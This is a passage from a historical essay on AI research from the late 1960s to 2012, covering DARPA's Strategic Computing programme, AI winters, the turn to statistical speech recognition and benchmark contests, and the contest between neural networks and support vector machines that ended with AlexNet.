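Jack Schwartz, a computer scientist from New York University, took over the office in 1987. He thought each expert system worked through clever programming for its own special case, and that a general shell might be impossible if no general principles lay behind these successes. On his first trip to the West Coast, he gave each project leader fifteen minutes or less to justify the funding. He let the two contracts run out, and neither company produced the shell that DARPA had wanted.

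Elsewhere in the programme, speech recognition and language understanding exceeded their targets, but computer vision fell well short. Admirers of DART, a military planning tool, say its use in the 1991 Gulf War repaid everything the programme had spent on AI. DARPA never formally announced a failure, but it shifted its attention to supercomputers for numerical work and let Strategic Computing fade away. (DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history, but withdrew the funding and never gave them full access to its files.) Koch and Peterson connect the disappointments of this period with the government's turn to scored contests.

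### The Lisp machine

McCarthy had invented Lisp, the usual language of symbolic AI, in 1958 to handle lists of symbols. While a Lisp program runs, the computer must keep checking whether each item is a number, a word or a list, and keep clearing unused lists from memory. Ordinary computers did this slowly. A Lisp machine was a single-user workstation with a processor designed to do much of this work in hardware. The main makers included Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., which both appear in Phillips's study of AI start-ups, *If It Works, It's Not AI* (1999).

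Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to many more kinds of customer than the Lisp machine makers did. Larger sales could pay for faster improvement, which Senator thinks is why the Lisp machine makers could not keep up. Customers also wanted software that fitted their existing systems. General Motors, which had invested in Teknowledge, insisted on programs in C, a widely used general-purpose language. Teknowledge had written its DARPA shell in Lisp, and its second contract did not let it spend the money on translating the shell into C.

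Cheap workstations ruined the Lisp machine business, but they can't explain why expert systems declined, because expert systems could run on cheaper machines too. Teknowledge sold a shell for IBM personal computers, and IntelliCorp converted its own to run on them. If computing power had been the main obstacle, cheaper machines should have made expert systems more popular. These machines reduced the cost of running rules, but writing the rules still cost about the same. Hooker's "hardware lottery" therefore fits the failure of Lisp machines better than the decline of expert systems.

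The companies that sold shells had a different problem. Senator argues that customers wanted finished systems with the knowledge already inside, because collecting it was the main expense. Haigh compares shells with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas that some people thought impractical, and start-ups with university connections sold both. Database companies such as Oracle prospered, but most buyers of shells could not develop the skills to use them. The two cases are not closely matched, but they suggest that hype and inexperienced founders were not enough to make a product fail if customers could use it.

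Programmers kept using rules after expert systems declined. In the 1990s they called the idea "business logic", as Haigh notes in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM), and also used it in network security. Database companies added rules to their products. Expert systems were no longer the main route to AI and became one technique among many in ordinary software.

### How many AI winters?

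An "AI winter" is a period when funding for AI and confidence in it collapse. In 1984, at the height of the boom, the Yale professor Drew McDermott warned a conference that inflated expectations could lead to one. In the worst case he imagined, start-ups would fail and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. Some of his colleagues had borrowed the name from nuclear winter, the global cooling that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war.

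The usual history, which Senator follows, has two AI winters, one from the mid-1970s to 1980 and another from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. Haigh denies that the first happened. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American professional society for computing, grew from 1,241 members in 1973, when Lighthill's report appeared, to 3,500 by mid-1978, much faster than the association as a whole. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common through the 1970s in a large collection of English texts.

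Supporters of the usual account can point to Lighthill's attack and to DARPA's stricter conditions. Both are compatible with Haigh's membership figures. Joining a society costs little, so membership can rise while the largest laboratories lose money. Haigh suspects that the elite laboratories suffered most and that their researchers, who wrote many of the memoirs, remembered their own troubles as the whole field's. His figures make a general collapse in the 1970s hard to believe, but they don't show how much money the field received.

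Haigh does accept the later winter. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and reached its lowest point around 1999. But he found no sign that universities dropped AI courses or that established professors left in large numbers. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

### Decline without a replacement

Researchers lost interest in expert systems before users did. Senator counted the words in paper titles and found that "expert systems" had disappeared from titles at the main American AI conference by the 1990s. At a separate conference for systems already in use, 8 of the 21 papers in 1991 still had "expert" in their titles, but only 1 of 17 did in 1995. The numbers are small and titles follow fashion, but the later decline at the second conference is consistent with the survival of rules in ordinary software.

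Neural networks lost ground in the 1960s, when symbolic AI had most of the money. Expert systems later had the money, the leading laboratories and the publicity, but declined anyway. Much of the money came after the method had shown some merit. Companies invested about $1 billion in 1985 alone, years after DENDRAL, MYCIN and the first version of XCON. Public funding had helped earlier, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). More money could not make rules cheap to write, and it may even have hastened the decline, because many companies tried the method at once and discovered the same costs.

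No single approach replaced expert systems. Around 1990 many researchers favoured case-based reasoning, in which a program adapts the solution of a similar past problem. Others turned to robots that reacted directly to their surroundings, or to programs that improved by a process modelled on evolution. Judea Pearl's Bayesian networks, described in his 1988 book, used proper probabilities instead of arbitrary certainty figures and won wide support over the following years. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 book, which became the standard AI textbook, covered many approaches and gave neural networks one of its 27 chapters.

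## How statistics replaced rules in speech recognition, 1969–1995

Speech recognition was one of the first parts of AI in which statistics replaced hand-written rules. The change began in the early 1970s, before the boom in expert systems, and was largely complete by the mid-1990s. It also made benchmarks a normal part of AI research.

### Pierce against speech research

In the 1960s John Pierce was a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. He had supervised the team that developed the transistor and had named the device, so funders listened to him. He chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee on machine translation, and its 1966 report (the ALPAC report) persuaded the US government to stop funding research on the subject. Liberman (2010), in *Fred Jelinek*, points out that the report also recommended basic research on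 language using computers, a part few people remember.

Pierce criticized speech recognition research in a 1969 letter to the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America. He compared its appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and wrote that most people in the field behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". His more serious complaint was that a typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and nobody learned anything the next researcher could use. He called this work "an experience, not an experiment". He also thought that no machine could take general dictation without roughly a native speaker's command of the language.

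Liberman thinks the letter did even more damage than the report. Most American companies and universities left the subject or kept to small problems, such as recognising single words from one familiar speaker. But from 1971 ARPA paid for a speech-understanding project at Carnegie Mellon University, at the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) and elsewhere. Koch and Peterson treat the project as a last attempt before a shortage of money that lasted until the mid-1980s.

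Pierce's letter also had little effect on IBM, which paid for its own research. The company set up a speech group in 1972, and Frederick Jelinek, an engineer from Cornell University, soon took charge of it. Jelinek recalled in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009) that IBM feared its customers would one day have all the computing power they needed, and that somebody suggested speech recognition would use a lot of it.

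### How a hidden Markov model recognises a word

Jelinek had trained in information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over noisy lines, and his group treated speech as a problem of that kind. A speaker has some words W in mind, and the voice and the microphone turn them into a signal A. The recogniser must work back from the signal to the words. It looks for the words that make this product as large as possible:

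P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor is the probability that a given sequence of words would produce the observed signal, and the second is the probability that anyone would say those words.

The first factor comes from a hidden Markov model, which represents a word as a series of states, roughly one for each sound. Each state has output probabilities, which give the chance of hearing each kind of noise while the speaker is in that state. It also has transition probabilities, which give the chance of staying in the state or moving to the next. The states are "hidden" because the recogniser receives only the noises and has to infer the states from them.

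Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recogniser must choose between "see" and "tea" and can sort each slice of sound only as a hiss or a hum. The model for each word has two states, a consonant and a vowel. In both models, the consonant produces a hiss with probability 0.9 and a hum with probability 0.1, and for the vowel these probabilities are reversed. The words differ in how long the consonant lasts. A speaker can draw out an "s", so from one slice to the next the model for "see" stays in the consonant with probability 0.6 and moves to the vowel with probability 0.4. A "t" is short, so for "tea" the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. Once in the vowel, both models stay there.

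The recogniser now receives three slices: hiss, hiss, hum. A path through the states must start in the consonant and end in the vowel, so each word has two possible paths.

| Path through the states | "see" | "tea" |
|---|---|---|
| consonant, consonant, vowel | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.1750 | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.1166 |
| consonant, vowel, vowel | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.0324 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.0648 |
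| Total, P(A given W) | 0.2074 | 0.1814 |

The sound alone makes "see" slightly more likely. But if the speaker has just said "a cup of", the next word might be "tea" with probability 0.2 and "see" with probability 0.001. Multiplying the probabilities from the sound by these gives about 0.036 for "tea" and 0.0002 for "see", so the recogniser writes "tea".

IBM's early system cut speech into hundredths of a second and sorted each slice into one of 200 kinds. A training procedure set the model's probabilities from recordings of known sentences, so nobody had to set them by hand. It started with rough guesses, estimated how often the speaker was in each state, corrected the probabilities to match, and repeated. To estimate P(W), the probability of a word sequence, the group counted how often each word followed the two words before it in a large body of text. Many sensible three-word sequences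 don't appear in a given collection, and a probability of zero would rule them out, so the group blended in the counts for word pairs and single words.

### Linguists, IBM and Carnegie Mellon

Many linguists thought counting words was a mistake in principle. In 1957 Noam Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse. Presumably neither had ever occurred in English, so he argued that any statistical model would have to rule out both equally, though only the first is grammatical. Later work showed that this isn't true of all statistical models, but the argument was influential at the time. In the late 1970s Liberman suggested to Kenneth Church, then a student at MIT, that he add probabilities to his grammar. Church answered by quoting one of his professors: "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake." Church later became a leading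 advocate of statistics.

Jelinek wrote that the members of IBM's group were "sure" a grammatical approach would beat their crude word counts, and in 1987 they commissioned a large collection of sentences with the grammar marked. They had also tried giving the model the parts of speech of the preceding words, but this did not help. Some more elaborate models did better, but not by enough to justify the extra complication. This is fairly good evidence that word counts won on merit, because the researchers had hoped for a different result.

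A study group under Allen Newell advised researchers in ARPA's 1970s speech recognition project to combine many kinds of knowledge, from acoustics to meaning. Carnegie Mellon's Hearsay system did this with separate modules that exchanged information. At the same university, two graduate students, James and Janet Baker, instead built a statistical system called Dragon out of hidden Markov models. Jelinek judged Dragon clearly the best recogniser in the project, but he was not neutral, since he had hired both Bakers.

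The participants disagree about which other systems counted as statistical. Jelinek grouped Harpy, another Carnegie Mellon system, with those that used templates and hand-written rules. Huang, Baker and Reddy say in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (2014) that Harpy, like Dragon, was based on hidden Markov processes. Raj Reddy led the Carnegie Mellon group, so he knew the system well, but he also had a reason to class it with the approach that succeeded.

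### The common task method

Koch and Peterson give the fullest account of how DARPA came to compare such systems. They interviewed 45 people, including managers from DARPA and the federal standards agency NIST, and researchers from BBN and Bell Laboratories. They read Edward Feigenbaum's papers at Stanford, old AI Magazine editorials, and transcripts of talks. They also searched 90,000 papers published by 14 leading AI venues between 1993 and 2018 for keywords tied to five approaches, and estimated when the number of papers on each rose or fell.

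According to Koch and Peterson, the new procedure came from Allen Sears, a programme manager at DARPA. In 1985 he had only a small budget for speech and wanted to see at once what it was buying. The procedure, later called the common task method, had four parts:

- Every team trained its system on the same data.
- Every team then ran its system on test recordings that it had not used in training.
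- One score, the share of words the system got right, decided the ranking.
- The winner got the grant, but all the teams had to disclose their methods.

Charles Wayne, who had come to DARPA from the National Security Agency, organised the first contest in 1987. BBN entered a system built on hidden Markov models, and Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon entered a rule-based one. To everyone's surprise, BBN won by a small margin. In 1988 DARPA invited five more teams, and this time the statistical system beat the rule-based one decisively. Koch and Peterson conclude that a crude score had settled a question left open by years of argument.

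The method also addressed Pierce's complaint about "glamour" and "deceit", since a fixed test left little room for either. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, thinks no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time. Researchers complained that it was like being back in first grade. But the tests gave newcomers a well-defined problem and the data to work on it, and let Wayne show his superiors steady progress before there was a product to sell.

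*A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) reports that researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing their own systems every hour, and that some groups took part in the evaluations without funding. *State-of-the-Art* (Campolo, 2025) compares this with other cases in which distrustful outsiders imposed numerical measures on a profession. In speech recognition, the imposed testing came to motivate researchers.

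### What the 1987 record adds

DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of a March 1987 workshop, sets out the rules for that month's tests, which its foreword calls a dress rehearsal. The contest looks less tidy in the proceedings than in later accounts.

Each site had to transcribe 100 recorded sentences about naval ships, with a vocabulary of roughly 1,000 words, and could choose between two sets of recordings. Ten speakers had recorded one set, for systems meant to work with any voice. Four speakers had recorded the other, for systems that trained on each speaker beforehand, which is an easier task. BBN's system trained on each speaker, and the rules did not require Carnegie Mellon to take the same test.

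BBN had also written the 2,200 sentences from which the organisers drew the test. Both sites had the full list, and some of the grammars they used to narrow down the possible sentences matched that list, including the test sentences. Each site could use its own scoring software. Both sites received the recordings about a month before the meeting, so the ban on tuning a system to those recordings depended on trust.

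The systems mixed rules and statistics, and differed mainly in how much they learned from recordings and how much people had to write down. Carnegie Mellon's system had more than 150 hand-written pronunciation rules, one of which let the "i" in "Columbia" turn into a "y", and hand-set limits on how long each sound could last. But it ranked candidate words partly by the probability of each sound. BBN wrote its pronunciation dictionary by hand.

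The rules were so loose that a narrow win in 1987 proves little. The 1988 result is stronger evidence, although Koch and Peterson give no scores for it. In its final report to DARPA, BBN claimed the highest accuracy to date on the government's 1,000-word test, but it was describing its own work.

### Did the contests cause the shift?

IBM had chosen statistics long before 1987. By about 1984 it had a recogniser with a 5,000-word vocabulary that ran in nearly real time, provided the speaker paused between words. Its researchers taught courses on their methods in 1980, 1983 and 1986. They also compared algorithms on fixed training and test sets, an idea that Liberman says Wayne adopted. Picone's *Continuous Speech Recognition Using Hidden Markov Models* dates the arrival of these models in speech processing to the mid-1970s. The contests therefore cannot have created the statistical approach,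 or even the practice of testing it on fixed data.

Carnegie Mellon had entered the rule-based system, but in 1987, before the decisive contest of 1988, it also developed Sphinx, a recogniser built on hidden Markov models. A later version of Sphinx had the highest accuracy in DARPA's 1992 evaluation. This switch is further evidence of the statistical approach's merit, although some of the researchers were returning to an approach their own students had tried in the 1970s.

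Computers had also become more powerful, and digital recordings more plentiful. John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's system, told Koch and Peterson that linguists used to dismiss hidden Markov models as "dumb engineering", largely because earlier computers were too weak, and digital recordings too scarce, to train them. Even in 1987 the machines were so slow that when visitors read sentences aloud at the two sites, the systems typically recognised three to five of them in half an hour. Huang and colleagues regard the statistical framework, along with computing power and large amounts of data, as the main force behind the field's progress. With the weaker computers and scarcer data of 1975, a contest might have had the opposite result or been inconclusive.

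The contests probably mattered more outside speech recognition. Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, report that the main conference on language processing had very few statistical papers in 1990 and very few non-statistical ones a decade later. Wayne's programme helped cause this change. After Jelinek asked DARPA in 1987 for a large public collection of American text, Wayne brought together the people who founded the Linguistic Data Consortium, which still distributes such data. Jelinek's personal persuasion also helped. In Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, Fernando Pereira recalls Jelinek "leading the charge" for data-driven methods at a DARPA workshop, though Pereira says he was not fully convinced at the time.

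The evidence is consistent with the view that the contests sped up a shift that had already begun by making an existing advantage visible, but it does not show how much they sped it up. DARPA's contests also decided who got grants, so the effect of the scores is hard to separate from the effect of the money. Koch and Peterson's count of papers cannot help, since it begins in 1993 and none of its 14 venues specialises in speech. Nearly all the surviving testimony comes from people on the winning side. Even the history that Reddy co-wrote names Hearsay, Dragon, Harpy and Sphinx, but not the system with the 150 rules.

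### From speech to translation and vision

IBM's group applied the same formula to translation, the subject that Pierce's committee had shut down. The program treated a French sentence as English that had been garbled by a noisy line, and looked for the most likely original. The training data came from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. In 1989 IBM gave other researchers its copy of the proceedings, with the matching sentences lined up.

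Translation was harder to score than speech because a sentence has many correct translations. BLEU, a measure from 2002, addressed this by comparing a program's output with several human translations. Its scores agreed well with human ratings in early trials. Church and Hestness recall the worry that researchers would game BLEU by letting a program adjust its own settings to raise its score, which could produce bad translations with high scores. They say that tuning programs this way worked remarkably well in practice.

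In computer vision, researchers at Bell Laboratories released MNIST, a set of handwritten digits adapted from a NIST collection, in the early 1990s. It became one of the best-known datasets in machine learning. Conferences began to hold contests without DARPA, some with prizes and later with corporate sponsors. Researchers who study document search had already been using shared tests since the 1960s. In language processing the change was abrupt. Church and Hestness say that evaluation sections were unusual in papers in the early 1990s but standard ten years later.

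### The case against benchmarks, and for them

Koch and Peterson complain that benchmarks narrowed research to accuracy. Their example is the learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples. Early machine learning papers often included one. Readers could see which method learned most from little data, so researchers had a reason to work on learning from less data. Tables of final accuracy have largely replaced these graphs. Koch and Peterson argue that this narrowing helped prepare the field for its later concentration on deep learning.

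A score can also be a poor guide to usefulness. Word accuracy counts a missed "the" as heavily as a missed "not". Church and Hestness describe "Godfrey's gap", named after their colleague Jack Godfrey, who noticed that systems did much better on academic tests than on the problems sponsors cared about. One reason is that test data usually comes from the same source as the training data, while real users say things nobody collected in advance. Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, add that chasing top scores displaces work with other disciplines and encourages claims of superhuman performance that could lead to another AI winter.

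Commercial interests have made this worse. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) examines the benchmarks that developers of current models choose to highlight. Many are presented as tests of general knowledge or reasoning but mostly test science and mathematics, and the study concludes that they serve more to position products in the market than to measure them. Wayne's contests avoided this problem because the funder, not the competitors, chose the test, although one competitor had written the sentences.

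Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts most of the criticisms but argues that benchmarks have been surprisingly good at ranking methods. According to statistical theory, researchers should keep a test set locked away, because a team that keeps adjusting its system to raise the score may fit the quirks of the test. Machine learning researchers instead put their test sets online and reused them for years. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. Yet popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs.

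Researchers tested this further with ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size. They trained the main network designs of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Their scores did not carry over from one dataset to another. A benchmark result can therefore be good evidence that one method beats another but poor evidence of how well either will do elsewhere.

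Hardt expects less of benchmarks for language models. These models train on huge amounts of web text, so a worse model may rank higher because it has seen more material like the test. Training every model on the same task-specific data before the test can correct for this. Rankings that combine many tasks are also unstable, and adding a weak model can change the order of the top models.

Hardt's reply does not answer Koch and Peterson's complaint, because a benchmark can rank methods reliably by accuracy without measuring how much data they need or whether anyone can understand them. ImageNot also compares only neural networks, so it cannot show whether a benchmark would rank a new kind of method fairly while computers are still too slow for it or the available datasets too small.

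## How the same neural networks lost in the 1990s and won in 2012

In 1989 Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, trained a neural network to read handwritten digits from American envelopes. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto won a major image recognition contest with AlexNet, a network whose design Koch and Peterson call "nearly identical" to LeCun's. Between those years, most machine learning researchers gave up on neural networks. Many preferred the support vector machine, which had a stronger mathematical basis.

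The case resembles a natural experiment in that the networks stayed roughly the same while conditions changed. It is an imperfect one because computers, datasets and training techniques all changed over those 23 years.

### Backpropagation and the revival of 1986

The hidden units of the 1960s could only be on or off. Backpropagation needs units whose output rises smoothly, and a common choice was the logistic curve, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which goes from 0 to 1. With such units, a slight change to any weight slightly changes the network's output, and calculus gives the size of the effect.

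The smallest example has one input x, one hidden unit h and one output y:

h = σ(w₁x) and y = σ(w₂h)

If the correct answer is t, the error is E = ½(y − t)². The rate at which each weight changes the error is:

- for w₂: (y − t) × y(1 − y) × h
- for w₁: (y − t) × y(1 − y) × w₂ × h(1 − h) × x

Both formulas begin with the same product, which measures the output unit's contribution to the error. The algorithm calculates it once and passes it back through w₂ to find the hidden unit's contribution. With x = 1, w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1 and t = 1, the rates are about −0.044 for w₂ and −0.022 for w₁, so raising either weight slightly reduces the error. The algorithm raises both slightly, w₂ by twice as much, and moves on to the next example.

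The formulas also explain why deep networks were hard to train. Each extra layer multiplies the correction by another factor like h(1 − h), which is never more than a quarter. Ten such factors shrink it to about a millionth, unless large weights compensate. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the method's inventors, says in the 2012 lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation* that researchers typically started with weights that were too small, so the corrections shrank to almost nothing.

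By Hinton's account, several people invented backpropagation independently. Paul Werbos published what was probably the first proper version in a 1974 thesis. David Rumelhart, Ronald Williams and Hinton found it in 1981, tried it on one problem and dropped it when it worked badly. Hinton tried the same problem again in 1985 with more success, and the three published a convincing demonstration in 1986. LeCun, who had developed a related method as a student in Paris, told Tom Mitchell on the podcast *Machine Learning* that photocopied chapters of a forthcoming book on neural networks were circulating at a 1986 summer school. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* credits the 1986 paper with setting off a new wave of enthusiasm.

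### LeCun's network for images

In a convolutional network, each unit in the first layer receives only a small patch of the image, such as 5 by 5 pixels, and all the units that detect the same feature share the same 25 weights. This is like sliding one small template across the picture and noting where it matches. If every hidden unit received every pixel instead, the network would have to learn what a pen stroke looks like separately for each place where one might appear. The next layer averages neighbouring results, so moving the digit slightly makes little difference. Later layers repeat both steps to detect larger shapes. Backpropagation sets the templates, so nobody has to design them.

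Sharing weights also keeps the network small. LeNet 1, an early version, needed about 100,000 multiplications to read a digit but had only about 3,000 weights. The 1989 network had 9,760 weights, and training it on 7,291 digits took three days on a workstation. LeCun recalled beating all earlier results on this data within two months of getting it. By the mid-1990s the research had led to commercial products that read the amounts on cheques.

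### The support vector machine

The rival method came from the same group at Bell Labs. Guyon (2016), in *Data Mining History*, dates its invention to 1991, when her colleague Bernhard Boser decided to program an algorithm by the mathematician Vladimir Vapnik.

Suppose that a straight line must separate two groups of points. Usually many lines will do, and a perceptron stops at the first one it finds. A support vector machine chooses the line with the widest empty margin on either side. If each point xᵢ has a label tᵢ of +1 or −1, the task is to find weights w and a constant b that

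make ‖w‖² as small as possible, while tᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every point.

The margin is 2/‖w‖ wide, so the smallest weights give the widest margin. Only the points at its edge, the "support vectors", affect the boundary. Corinna Cortes and Vapnik later developed a version that tolerates a few points on the wrong side.

A straight line can't compute XOR, as the critics of the perceptron knew. It can if the machine also receives the product of the two inputs, because v₁ + v₂ − 2v₁v₂ equals 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. But an image of 400 pixels has about a billion products of four pixels, far too many to list. Guyon's contribution, the "kernel trick", avoids the list. The method only ever needs to compare pairs of images, and raising an ordinary comparison to a power has the same effect as comparing all the products. With two inputs and the power 2:

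(x₁z₁ + x₂z₂)² = x₁²z₁² + 2(x₁x₂)(z₁z₂) + x₂²z₂²

The left side takes a few multiplications however many products appear on the right.

Researchers liked that this method's training problem is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point, so anyone who solves it correctly gets the same answer, whereas a neural network's error has many low points and training can end at a different one each time. They also liked that Vapnik's theory gave a limit on how much worse the machine could do on new examples than on its training data, provided both came from the same source. A wide margin tightened that limit, even when the machine used a billion products.

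Neural networks had no comparable theory. *Learning Algorithms for Classification* (LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, 1995) calls it "somewhat of a mystery" that a network with about 123,300 weights, trained on 60,000 digits, could do well on new ones.

### A small gap on handwritten digits

Vapnik, Cortes and Guyon were co-authors of that 1995 paper, which makes it an unusually fair source. It compares the methods on MNIST, with 10,000 digits for testing:

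| Method | Errors | Training time | Time to read a digit | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet 4 | 1.1% | 14 days | 0.03 seconds | 0.07 megabytes |
| LeNet 5 | 0.9% | 20 days | 0.04 seconds | 0.24 megabytes |
| Support vector machine | 1.1% | 10 days | 2 seconds | 11 megabytes |

The error rates are uncertain by about 0.1 percentage points, or ten test digits. Adding artificially distorted digits to the training data also helped LeNet 5. A combination of three copies of LeNet 4 had the lowest error rate, 0.7 percent.

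The gap had not widened by 1998, when LeCun's *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* reported error rates of 0.8 to 1.4 percent for versions of the support vector machine. LeNet-5 had an error rate of 0.95 percent, which fell to 0.8 percent when distorted digits were added to its training data.

The support vector machine's result was arguably more impressive because it didn't rely on built-in knowledge of images. A convolutional network's design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related, but the support vector machine would have done just as well if the pixels of every image had been scrambled in the same way. It could therefore be applied to other kinds of data without a new design.

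### Why researchers left

Neural networks read digits as accurately as support vector machines, or slightly more so, so accuracy on digits can't have driven researchers away from them. Nor can their speed once trained, because LeNet 5 read a digit fifty times as fast as the support vector machine. Training took longer, but LeCun and colleagues thought this almost irrelevant to customers.

Ease of use is a better explanation. In the lecture, Hinton acknowledges that support vector machines needed less expertise and gave repeatable results, while Koch and Peterson describe the "art-like fiddling" and repeated attempts that neural networks required. A researcher without an expert to help could reasonably expect better results from a support vector machine.

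Theory also influenced which methods researchers favored. In 1995 Larry Jackel, who led the Bell Labs group, bet Vapnik that by 2000 there would be a theory of why large neural networks worked so well. Vapnik bet that there would not, and also that nobody would be using them by 2005. No such theory existed by 2000, and people were still using the networks in 2005, so each man lost the bet he had proposed. Mitchell recalls that researchers who used probability models in the 1990s liked to call their methods "principled", implying that other methods were not.

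Such preferences affected which papers were published. People in the field joked that putting "neural networks" in a title reduced a paper's chances at NIPS, one of the main conferences. In about 2012 the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and others on the grounds that it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design a vision system. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* recounts this rejection in a prologue added to a reprint. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, who wrote the prologue, had created AlexNet and were hardly neutral, and the reviewers may have had other objections.

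Hinton thinks the real problem was that computers were thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small. This is compatible with the other explanations, because with the data of the 1990s, researchers could choose the method with better theory and lose almost no accuracy. On small datasets, they might even gain some. Dotan and Milli (2019) note in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* that support vector machines and several other methods often do better than deep learning when there are few examples.

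Leaving was therefore reasonable for most individuals, but it was less reasonable for the whole field to treat the question as settled. LeCun and colleagues, including Vapnik, had predicted in 1995 that the advantage of neural networks would become "more striking" as databases grew.

### Canadian support

Neural networks were already in disrepute when Hinton began graduate work in Edinburgh in 1972, according to Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth*. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which funds basic research without requiring an application, helped attract him to Toronto in 1987, but its support ended in the mid-1990s. In 2004 Hinton persuaded the institute to start a new programme on neural computation, which brought together LeCun, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, and others. The funding was modest, but the programme gave researchers who had trouble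 publishing elsewhere a place to exchange ideas.

This money arrived before the results, and it probably helped more by keeping people in the field than by funding the method that eventually won. In the 2000s much of the group's effort went into unsupervised learning, which lets a network find patterns in unlabelled data before it sees any labelled examples. AlexNet did not use this step, but Hinton and two of his students built it with techniques that his laboratory had recently developed or promoted.

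### ImageNet, 2012

Fei-Fei Li and colleagues built ImageNet by collecting pictures from the web and paying people to label them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. It grew to more than 15 million images in about 22,000 categories. From 2010 an annual contest used a subset with 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each test image, and the organisers counted an error if none was right.

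| Entry in 2012 | Errors |
|---|---|
| One AlexNet | 18.2% |
| Five networks averaged | 16.4% |
| Seven networks averaged, two with extra training data | 15.3% |
| Runner-up | 26.2% |

The winning error rate was 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. This usual comparison slightly overstates the method's advantage, because two of the seven networks behind the winning result had first trained on the whole of ImageNet. A single network without the extra data still beat the runner-up by eight percentage points. The runner-up averaged several programs that learned to classify images from a statistical summary of features that people had designed.

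AlexNet had 60 million weights, about 6,000 times as many as LeCun's 1989 network, and was trained on about 165 times as many images. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained it for five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs), chips made for video games. Drawing a game means doing the same simple arithmetic for many pixels at once, and most of a neural network's work is also simple arithmetic that a chip can do in parallel. Each GPU had only 3 gigabytes of memory, so the team split the network between the two.

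Several newer techniques helped. One was a simpler unit that outputs its total when that is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is 1 whenever it is active, so it does not shrink the corrections that backpropagation sends back. In a test, a small network learned six times as fast with these units as with the older smooth ones. The team also used "dropout", which switches off a random half of the hidden units in some layers at each training step, so that no unit can rely too much on particular others. Cropping and mirroring the images gave the network 2,048 versions of each. Krizhevsky and colleagues say that without these extra versions they would have had to use a much smaller network.

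The result impressed computer vision researchers, but some asked whether other groups could reproduce it and whether it would extend to other tasks, such as locating several objects in one picture. Within a year or two it had clearly done both, and most of the field switched to neural networks. The switch is good evidence of the networks' merit, because many of the researchers who switched had spent their careers designing features by hand and had reason to hope the result was a fluke.

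### Earlier networks on graphics processors

Neural networks had benefited from GPUs before AlexNet. Koch and Peterson credit Andrew Ng and his students at Stanford with showing in 2007 that GPUs could greatly speed up training, but Hooker cites work on neural networks and GPUs from as early as 2004.

The most successful predecessor came from Dan Cireşan, Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues in Switzerland. In 2011 their convolutional network won a contest in recognising German traffic signs, with about half the error rate of people who took the same test. The group's error rate on MNIST was below 0.3 percent, close to the estimated human rate of 0.2 percent. Krizhevsky and colleagues cite this work and describe their own two-GPU design as somewhat similar.

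The reaction was muted partly because vision researchers regarded MNIST as a toy and traffic signs are a narrow subject. One sceptic had told Hinton that only results on the real-world datasets they used would convince vision researchers. ImageNet was such a dataset, and it let everyone see the network beat the established methods on the same pictures. The benchmark probably determined which of neural networks' wins people noticed, though it didn't make the networks better.

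### How much of the design was new?

Koch and Peterson's claim that deep learning won without a major intellectual advance can be partly tested. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network. The original handwritten digits had probably been lost, so he shrank MNIST digits to the same size and trained the network on them in 90 seconds on a laptop.

| Version of the 1989 network | Errors |
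|---|---|
| Original result | 5.0% |
| Karpathy's rebuilt version | 4.1% |
| With seven times the data | 2.7% |
| With modern techniques and the original amount of data | 1.6% |
| With both | 1.25% |

The modern techniques, which included dropout, the simpler units and slightly shifted copies of the images, cut errors by about 60 percent without a larger network or new data. In 1989 they would have lengthened training from three days to nearly twelve, which would have been inconvenient but feasible. New ideas therefore contributed more than Koch and Peterson allow, at least on this small task. Fast computers may have helped people find those ideas, since experimenting is easier when a run takes 90 seconds. Karpathy also concluded that further large gains would need a bigger network and therefore more compute.

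### The hardware lottery

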